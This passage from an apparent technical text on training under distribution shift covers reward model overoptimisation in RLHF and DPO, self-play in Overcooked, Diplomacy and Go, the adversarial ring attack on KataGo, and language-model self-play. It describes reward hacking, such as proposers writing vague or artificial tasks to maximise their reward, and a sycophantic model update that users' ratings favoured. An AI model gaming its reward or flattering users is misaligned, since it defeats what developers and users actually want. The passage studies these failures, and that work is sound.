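| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 samples therefore gives customers no better replies than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million eliminates the gain. Developers who looked only at the reward model's score would see an improvement with each increase in the number of samples.

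The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at 1.36, at a distance of about 2.7, and falls back to its starting value at about 7.4. These distances aren't directly comparable to those for best-of-$n$ sampling, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement.

The formulas fit well. Gao and colleagues chose the first one after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They are less sure why it holds. They attribute most of the fall in quality, and most of the $\beta$ term, to replies that had moved outside the reward model's training data. Ordinary noise may be part of the reason the formula holds, but it can't explain why quality fell. If a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error,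 and both vary equally and follow a normal distribution, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but the true quality still rises with the score.

Making the reward model larger reduced $\beta$ smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Developers often add a penalty on this distance, but here the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

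### How far the data allow developers to go

Developers can't see the true curve, so they need another way to decide when to stop. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each. They optimised an assistant against one model and checked it with the other. At first the two scores agreed, but later the checking model gave lower scores. This is an easy way to detect overoptimisation, though it can fail. If both halves contain only replies that apologise once or twice, both models may give higher scores for every extra apology.

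In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the stopping point depends on the amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable improvement from $M$ comparisons, with a divergence of at most $K$ nats, grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The two terms have a similar origin. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ replies, so however developers use them, they can only choose the best of a limited number. The divergence limits how selective the policy can be among those replies. If $K$ is much larger than $\log M$, the policy is optimising beyond what the data can support, and ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

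They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with each amount of data. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is unsettled, but the results show that returns diminish fast. This 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

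This is discouraging for a company that plans to fix its reward model by collecting more of the same comparisons. But the theory assumes that developers choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about their quality. If they compare replies from an assistant that has already improved, they concentrate on good replies, and the limit no longer applies in the same form. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

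### Why a low average error isn't enough

Developers can't test a reward model on old replies and infer that any policy trained on it will be good. In the example of the apologising assistant, the reward model is wrong by 3 points on the one reply in 1,000 that apologises excessively and right on the rest, so its average error is 0.003. It ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because only about 0.2% of pairs contain an excessive apology. Yet the policy that maximises its score apologises in every sentence and has a true quality of −1.

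Write $\epsilon$ for the reward model's average error on the old policy's replies, and $C$ for the largest factor by which the new policy has increased the probability of any reply. The average error on the new policy's replies is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,|\hat r - r| = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,|\hat r - r|\right] \le C\epsilon$$

A policy that apologises in every sentence makes such replies 1,000 times as probable as they were under the old policy, so the bound is $C\epsilon = 1{,}000 \times 0.003 = 3$, which is exactly the reward model's average error on its replies. Best-of-$n$ sampling can't increase any reply's probability by more than a factor of $n$, so with 147 samples the bound is $147 \times 0.003 \approx 0.44$, and the actual average error is 0.41. A low error on old replies is therefore useful only while the policy stays close to the old one.

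There is a similar theoretical result for reward models fitted to comparisons. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy trained on the reward model that best fits the data can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the data give enough coverage. A pessimistic reward model lowers the score of any reply for which there is little evidence. This would stop the assistant from apologising in every sentence, because the staff have hardly ever judged such replies. For the same reason, it would also discourage an excellent new way of explaining a repair.

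### Collecting fresh judgements

The obvious remedy is to ask people about the replies that the assistant is giving now. This resembles DAgger, except that people compare the learner's own outputs instead of showing it what to do. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week at the AI company Anthropic:

1. They trained the best assistant they could with the current reward model.
2. Crowdworkers talked to it and compared its replies.
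3. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model.
4. They trained a new assistant on that model, and started again.

Step 2 adds examples of replies that already score highly, which the old data lack. The reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and Bai and colleagues blamed the shortage of such examples.

They checked whether the source of the comparisons mattered or only their number. One assistant learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models, and another learned from a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 each from early models, best-of-$n$ sampling and the newer assistants. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

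The new reward models were still least accurate on the newest replies. The final one agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early replies, 70% of those from best-of-$n$ sampling and 67% of those from the newer assistants. Since it had trained on all three kinds of data, this decline may reflect the fact that good replies are often harder to tell apart, rather than an out-of-date reward model. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its helpfulness reward model was 80.7% accurate when people thought one reply was significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. As the assistant improves, each new comparison may therefore be less useful for training the reward model.

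Meta also collected new comparisons every week and used them to train five successive versions of its assistant. Up to the third version, Meta trained each one only on the best outputs of the previous version. The assistant improved overall, but by the third version it had become worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best outputs from all earlier versions, which it says solved the problem. Data from only the latest version can be too narrow, because skills that version seldom uses disappear from the training set.

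### Does repeating the process solve the problem?

The formula for reinforcement learning gives an optimistic prediction. If developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one reward model gave no gain at a distance of 7.4. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give a gain of about 2.6. If developers stopped each round at its peak, the total gain would grow by 1.36 per round, without limit. Gao and colleagues don't expect this to hold for many rounds. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up, and they said both assumptions needed testing.

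In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions and the judge compared its answers. With each round, the reward model's scores came closer to the judge's, and the policy improved. But for most methods the gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

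Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. By the fourth round, this method used four times as much data as in the first, so its success might be due only to quantity. A second method, which trained the reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, is a better test of freshness because it used the same amount of data every round. It also did much better than a single round. Beyond about 200 nats from the starting policy, the first-round policy's true score collapsed below zero, while the scores of the policies from repeated collection stayed positive.

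Combining the reward models from different rounds was less successful. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores did no better than using the latest model alone. At 160 million parameters, combining them worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. The most reliable method restarted from the original policy each time, as Bai and colleagues had done. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward model had new data. Long training had made the policy's answers less varied, which left it with fewer alternatives to learn from. Bai and colleagues also worried about losing variety, so they collected comparisons from several versions of their assistant at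 once.

This is a problem for the simplest form of online training, in which a company keeps updating the same model for as long as it is in use. Christiano's low-stakes argument depends on more training correcting a policy's mistakes, but in this experiment it didn't. The company may have to keep its original model and all its old comparisons, and regularly start training again. With restarts, the distances no longer accumulate from round to round, so Wolf and colleagues' results aren't a clean test of the formula. Their policy also had only 410 million parameters, and larger models may recover more easily.

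Fresh comparisons also cost money and take time, as the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out. Cursor can update Composer every few hours because its users' reactions are a by-product of their work. A company that pays people to compare replies has to wait for the results, and in the meantime every update makes the assistant's replies less like the ones those people last judged.

### Skipping the reward model

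Some methods train the policy directly on stored comparisons, with no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a question where people preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is now a setting that controls how strongly the method holds the policy near its starting point. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. It is cheap, because the policy never has to write anything during training.

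The method therefore has no reward model to become out of date, but its data can still become so. Suppose the starting policy gives the preferred reply 40% of the time, the rejected reply 40% of the time, and a third reply that nobody has judged 20% of the time. After training, the figures are 20%, 5% and 75%. The preferred reply is now four times as probable as the rejected one, so with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the assistant now mostly gives the reply that nobody has judged.

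Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues also describes such methods. Their measure of quality, how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, also rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. A simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

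Researchers still disagree about why these methods overoptimise. Rafailov and colleagues blamed missing data, as in the example with three replies. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which data coverage didn't convincingly explain why training on stored replies did worse than training on new ones. The paper points instead to the part of the loss that should keep the policy near its starting point. That part acts like a penalty on the KL divergence when the replies come from the current policy, but when they come from the starting policy, it does so only while the two policies are similar. The restraint therefore weakens as the policy moves away from its starting point.

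Their remedy is to weight each stored comparison by how much more probable its two replies have become:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

Comparisons between replies that the current policy would still write then count for more. If the two policies can produce the same replies, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on fresh replies with fresh judgements. The weights can be extremely large or small, because a reply's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If each of 200 words becomes 5% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as probable. A few comparisons could then determine the entire update. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but no longer exact.

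They report that this reduces overoptimisation and works better than other remedies, especially when developers let the policy move far from its starting point. It is also much cheaper than collecting new judgements. But like reweighting old support tickets, it can't supply information that isn't in the data. If no stored comparison contains a reply that apologises in every sentence, developers can't learn what people think of such replies by reweighting the comparisons.

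### What fresh judgements can't repair

Write $h$ for the score that the company's supervisors would give a reply if they judged it, averaged over many supervisors. The reward model's error then has two parts:

$$\hat r - r = (\hat r - h) + (h - r)$$

The first part is the difference between the reward model's scores and the supervisors' judgements. It grows as the assistant moves away from the old data. The second part is the difference between the supervisors' judgements and the truth. Fresh judgements from the same supervisors reduce the first part but leave the second unchanged.

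Reducing only the first part may not help the customer. Suppose the assistant can give three kinds of reply, including excessive apologies and invented warranty clauses. The supervisors would dislike the apologies if they saw them, but they still approve of the invented clauses.

| Reply | Old reward model | Supervisors | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises in every sentence | 2 | −1 | −1 |
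| Invents a warranty clause | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Gives a correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An assistant trained on the old reward model apologises in every sentence. The company collects fresh judgements and trains a new reward model that matches the supervisors perfectly. The old model had overrated apologies and, by accident, underrated invented warranty clauses. With both errors corrected, the assistant stops apologising and starts inventing clauses. Its approval among supervisors rises from −1 to 1.5, but its true quality is still −1.

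Random errors are much less of a problem because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiments with noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong, and the achievable reward still grew in roughly the same way. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and the reward model learns them as if they were part of what people want.

Most of the evidence on overoptimisation therefore concerns only the first part of the error. In the experiments of Gao, Wolf and Aouad and their colleagues, a gold model both provided the labels and defined the truth. The real score served both purposes in the frozen-reward test on Atari games, so none of these judges could make systematic errors. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and mention labellers who choose outputs that only appear to do what they want. Bai and colleagues used real people,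 but crowdworkers both supplied the judgements and decided which assistant was better, so the test would have missed any mistake they made consistently. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had fresh ratings from actual users, and those ratings favoured flattery.

Developers can also introduce a systematic error through the question they ask raters. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful behaviour, they told crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and choose the *more* harmful of two replies. The comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a good answer to a difficult request. Many of the assistants trained at that stage answered every slightly sensitive question in the same exaggerated way, and some recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Collecting more comparisons under the same instructions would not have filled this gap. The researchers partly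 fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help, and they planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

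## Does self-play prepare a system for other players?

The support company has to pay people to judge replies, and those people sometimes approve bad ones. The developers of a Go program don't have this problem, because the rules determine exactly who has won. They don't need users to supply the inputs either. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself, so it can produce as much on-policy data as the developers' computers can generate.

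A program trained by self-play faces people and other programs after release. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average score of program $\pi$ when $\sigma$ controls the other side, self-play measures $u(\pi,\pi)$, but in deployment $\sigma$ can be any person or program. Whether a program that does well against its copies also does well against others depends largely on the kind of game.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

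Suppose a footballer takes a penalty. The chance of scoring depends on where the kick goes and which way the goalkeeper dives:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick goes left | 50% | 90% |
| Kick goes right | 80% | 60% |

A kicker who randomly goes left a third of the time scores 70% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. No other strategy guarantees more, and the keeper also has a strategy that holds any kicker to 70%. These two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has such a guaranteed value $v$.

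A change of opponent therefore does not hurt a player with an equilibrium strategy. Against a beginner who always dives left, the kicker still scores 70%. (Always kicking right would score 80%, so the equilibrium strategy does not get the best possible result against a weak opponent.) *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is why programs that have never met a human can beat human experts at games like Go.

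Self-play can find such strategies if the learners have low regret. Suppose a kicker and a keeper train against each other for many rounds, and each ends with an average regret of at most $\epsilon$. Write $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for their average strategies and $\bar u$ for the kicker's average score. Some kicking strategy scores at least $v$ against $\bar q$, and the kicker did at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best one, so $\bar u \ge v - \epsilon$. The keeper's low regret means that no fixed way of diving would have held the kicker below $\bar u - \epsilon$. Together these give

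$$\min_q u(\bar p, q) \ge \bar u - \epsilon \ge v - 2\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, the average kicking strategy scores at least 68% of the time against any keeper, including one unlike any in training. Debate between two copies of a model can have the same structure, but the guarantee then covers only winning the judge's verdict.

The proof concerns the average strategy and requires low regret relative to *every* strategy, including those that neither learner has tried. A learner that trains only to beat its latest copy can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

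### When players have to cooperate

Now suppose that two cooks share a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor. They score 1 if they walk in the same direction and 0 if they collide:

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Cook goes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Cook goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

If an untrained cook goes clockwise 51% of the time, its copy earns 0.51 by going clockwise and 0.49 by going anticlockwise. Training makes going clockwise slightly more common, which increases its advantage, until both copies always go clockwise. A second pair that starts at 49% ends up always going anticlockwise. Each pair gets a perfect score, but a cook from one pair scores 0 with a cook from the other. If people go anticlockwise 90% of the time, the clockwise cook scores 0.1 with them.

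More self-play can't fix this, since both pairs already play perfectly with their own copies. A cook could guarantee an average of 0.5 with any partner by choosing at random, but that is half of what two cooks with the same convention achieve. Carroll and colleagues mention a real case in which programs trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

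The guarantee also fails with three or more players, even if the total score is fixed. Suppose three players each stake 1, and any two who name each other split the third player's stake. A program that has learned to ally with player 2 gains 0.5 in every training game. If it then plays with two people who usually ally with each other, it loses 1 and can't prevent this by changing only its own choice.

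### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for points. They used five kitchens, including one with a ring-shaped corridor. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with a varied population of agents that were also learning. A third kind trained with a program that imitated people. The researchers built this program from half of their recordings of human play, about eight games per kitchen, and used the other half to build a separate imitator for testing.

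The self-trained agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the test imitator. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the imitator scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of those types in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

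Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because people adapt. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-trained agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to stay out of the agents' way, which the imitator couldn't do, so tests with simulated humans can exaggerate the harm. But in a kitchen with two pots, people couldn't compensate for the self-trained agent, which used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the other.

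Carroll and colleagues doubted that training with imitators helped merely because the imitators behaved more randomly and so showed the agent more situations. Their reason was that training with a varied population didn't solve the problem. But they accepted that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

Later work has found that the kind of variety matters, because a population of strong players, however varied, leaves out people who prefer a lower-scoring strategy. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained there with a varied population whose members all made onion soup because it scored best. When the agent played with a person who wanted to make tomato soup, it spoiled that person's plan.

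*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent to cope with several deliberately different conventions. People scored higher with it than with an expert human partner, but the test covered only the ring-shaped kitchen and the result was only just significant ($p = 0.045$). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agent outperformed earlier ones when paired with programs that imitate people.

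### Alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which players compete for control of Europe. It normally has seven players, but a two-player version lets researchers compare the two kinds of game under nearly the same rules. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA for each version through self-play, without any human games. In "no-press" games, players can't talk and have to coordinate through their moves alone.

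In the two-player version, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player version, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, got 11% of the points, below the 14.3% that equally strong players would average. One SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA got only 1.1%.

These scores make sense if the programs have different conventions. In Diplomacy, one player's unit can support another's attack, but only if both players choose the same attack. A player who supports a different attack wastes the move, even if that plan would have been equally good had everyone followed it. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start. When one copy of either version played with six copies of the other, it scored only 3% to 8%. Both versions had the same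 algorithm and rules, so this is a real example of the situation with the two pairs of cooks.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play alone doesn't guarantee good cooperation with people, even with infinite computation. Starting from a program that imitates people doesn't guarantee it either, because further self-play gradually moves the program away from human play.

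Their new program, Diplodocus, keeps a link to human play throughout training. The researchers first train an imitation policy $\tau$ on human games. During self-play, each simulated player then maximises

$$u(\pi,\pi_{\text{others}}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where the second term penalises distance from human play and $\lambda$ sets its strength. After many rounds of planning, the probability of a move $a$ with an expected score of $Q(a)$ is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people choose a northern attack 90% of the time and a southern one 10%. If both are equally good, a simulated player keeps the human proportions. If the southern attack scores 0.02 more, it chooses that attack 12% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, but almost always with $\lambda = 0.0001$.

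Diplodocus plans as if the players had a range of $\lambda$ values, then usually plays with a very low one itself. It therefore models other players as following human conventions and looks for the move that scores best against them. Developers use the same kind of penalty with learned reward models to keep a policy where the scores are reliable. In Diplomacy the score is exact, and the penalty keeps the modeled players realistic.

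Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Four programs, including these two, played 50 games each, always with six people who didn't know which player was the program. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

| Program | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger link to human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
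| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker link to human play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | To do well against the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA's score was close to the 14.3% of an average player, so calling it a failure is a little harsh. But DORA had beaten top players in the two-player version, and it lost that advantage. The researchers say the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The results are stronger evidence for using a model of human play than for any particular way of using it.

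### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The two-player version of DORA also had weaknesses. A program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of the time. DORA had learned to beat copies of itself and top human players, but its strategy was still far from one that no opponent could exploit.

A more striking example is KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and is much stronger than the best people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also use KataGo's neural network to predict its moves. The first attacker won when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers added a simple rule to prevent this, a new attacker learned a better strategy, which is to get KataGo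 to build a ring of connected stones and then surround and capture the ring.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a superhuman setting. Even with ten million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. In the games KataGo loses to it, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

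Go is a two-player game with strictly opposed goals, so an unbeatable strategy exists, but KataGo had only approximated it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the same weakness, KataGo's developer explained that rings of stones are rare in self-play, so the program had too little data to learn how to handle them, and what it had learned about other groups of stones didn't transfer well enough. The copies shared this weakness, so self-play didn't train any of them to test for it.

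Suppose self-play produces a dangerous ring once in 10 million games. KataGo would encounter about five in 50 million games, and misjudging all of them would barely affect its win rate. An attacker who produces a ring in every game makes it 10 million times as common. Low average error in self-play doesn't protect KataGo from this attacker, just as a reward model's low error on old replies doesn't protect a policy that mostly writes new ones.

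### Training against the attacks

KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness.

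| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
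| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none made them impossible. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defended program used 4,096 steps, and *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to new ones that used rings of slightly different shapes. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but practice on one shape didn't prepare the program well for another.

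With the network type ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining one, because playing a single opponent with the program's own strengths and habits discourages exploration. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or updating the program while attackers are learning to exploit it, which is a form of online training. Online training could work quite well because defending against known attacks takes little computation, although in their experiment finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

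How much these weaknesses matter depends on who the system will face. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of someone exploiting them. Self-play prepared KataGo very well to be a practice partner, but not to face an opponent who can practise against a fixed copy until they find a way to win. Anyone can download KataGo and do that.

### Language models that set their own tasks

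Developers have also adapted self-play to language models and to tasks without an opponent. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a proposer writes a task and a solver attempts it several times. The two can be the same model. A program such as the Python interpreter or Lean checks each attempt, and the solver receives a reward for every correct one. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeeds, and $s$ is neither 0 nor 1, the proposer typically receives a reward of $1 - s$. For example, it receives 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right once in four attempts.

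*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses this scheme without any outside collection of tasks. For example, the model writes a short program and an input, the computer runs the program, and the solver must predict the output. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs, is safe and gives the same result every time. The reference answers are therefore reliable even though no person has looked at them.

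Reliable answers don't make the tasks useful, however. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) discusses a proposer that scores $1 - 2|s - 0.5|$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, so it scores highest when the solver succeeds half the time. If the proposer writes a question so vague that "yes" and "no" are equally defensible, and records "yes" as the answer, a solver that guesses will be right half the time. The proposer then gets the maximum score of 1 for a task that teaches nothing. The paper's remedy is a filter that accepts only well-formed tasks.

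*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) blames this kind of reward hacking for long self-play runs that stop improving, because the proposer turns to artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. The paper adds a third role, a guide that scores each invented problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver hasn't yet solved. On theorem proving in Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems after 200 rounds of self-play than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. This is strong evidence for practice aimed at known problems, as with AlphaProof's variants, but weaker evidence that self-play prepares a model for problems nobody has specified.

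Software bugs show the drift more directly because researchers can compare invented bugs with other kinds. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model inserts bugs into software and repairs them. With simple instructions, it mostly made superficial one-line changes, which taught it little. With better instructions, self-play outperformed training only on repairing bugs from earlier rounds, so a supply of new bugs that keeps up with the solver seems to help.

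*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) measured whether skill gained in self-play carries over. A model inserted bugs into correct programs and tried to repair each one four times. It earned a reward for bugs that it repaired in only some of those attempts. Unit tests, which run the code on prepared examples, determined whether a program was broken or repaired, but not whether a bug was realistic. For example, a programmer might write 31 days instead of 30 in a refund calculation, while the model might make the calculation fail only for order numbers divisible by 17. Either bug makes the program fail the tests, and the model may earn more for the second because it's harder to find.

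The researchers tested the model on 127 bug-repair tasks it hadn't trained on. The bugs came from people, from two language models (including the one self-play started from), and from people who had edited a model's faulty code. As self-play continued, the model got better at repairing the bugs it inserted, but its performance on the test bugs rose at first and then fell. The drop was largest on bugs that people had written or edited.

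Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. They mixed these into the repair practice and gave the proposer extra reward for bugs that resembled them. The average repair rate rose to roughly 36%, 7 percentage points higher than with plain self-play. The gain was 11 points on bugs from language models, but only 3.4 points on bugs that people had written or edited.

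As in Diplomacy, adding outside examples undid some of the damage from self-play alone. But the reference set covers only certain sources, and the test used the same ones. Even the "human" bugs came from annotators told to break working programs with a few small, realistic edits, so the results may not carry over to mistakes that programmers make by accident. *SWE-growth* (2026) aims closer to such mistakes. It prepares its bug-writing model with examples based on problems that developers actually fixed, and its goal is better repair of real issues held out of training.

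## Can synthetic tasks and data stand in for real ones?

Synthetic tasks include bugs that a model inserts into working code and support questions that a model writes for a company's assistant to practise on. Developers can produce these tasks without waiting for customers or reading private messages. They can also write questions about a router that hasn't gone on sale yet. Whether this practice prepares the assistant for real customers depends first on how well the synthetic questions cover what customers actually ask.

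### What a synthetic score can guarantee

Write $P(x)$ for the probability of a question in deployment and $Q(x)$ for its probability in the synthetic set. Suppose no real question is more than $w$ times as likely in deployment as in the synthetic set, so $P(x) \le w\,Q(x)$ for every $x$. The argument that limited a reward model's error on new replies then also limits the error rate of the assistant $f$ on real questions:

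$$\epsilon_P(f) = \sum_{x:\ f \text{ wrong}} P(x) \;\le\; w \sum_{x:\ f \text{ wrong}} Q(x) = w\,\epsilon_Q(f)$$

If $w = 50$ and the assistant fails on 0.1% of synthetic questions, it fails on at most 5% of real ones.

Suppose 10% of customers ask about the new router, but only 0.2% of the synthetic questions do. The ratio for those questions is 50. If the assistant gets half of them wrong and everything else right, its error rate is 0.1% on the synthetic set and 5% in real use. If the synthetic set never mentions the router, $Q(x) = 0$ for those questions and no finite $w$ satisfies the condition. There is then no bound, and an assistant with a perfect synthetic score could get every router question wrong.

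An assistant often does much better than the bound, because it can generalise to questions it hasn't seen. The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a network that learns to recognise forks from pictures of forks with three or five tines. The training set has no forks with four tines, so the bound covers them no better than it covers unrelated objects. But a network that has learned that forks have tines and a handle will probably recognise a four-tined fork. The essay predicts more errors on forks with two or six tines, which lie outside the range of the examples.

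Developers also can't calculate $w$ unless they know $P$. A sample of real questions helps them estimate the ratio for common questions but gives them little information about rare ones, and they have no sample for a product they haven't released.

### Making the simulation vary

Robotics researchers faced this problem early, because training a robot in the real world is slow and the robot breaks things. They train in simulation instead, but a simulator with slightly wrong friction or lighting doesn't show the robot the conditions it will face. To cover more conditions, developers can use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random in the hope that real conditions fall within the range.

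Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network only on simulated images to locate objects on a table. They randomized the textures, lighting and camera positions rather than trying to make the images realistic, and the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year earlier, the CAD2RL project had used a similar method to train a drone to fly indoors, randomizing the walls, lights and furniture.

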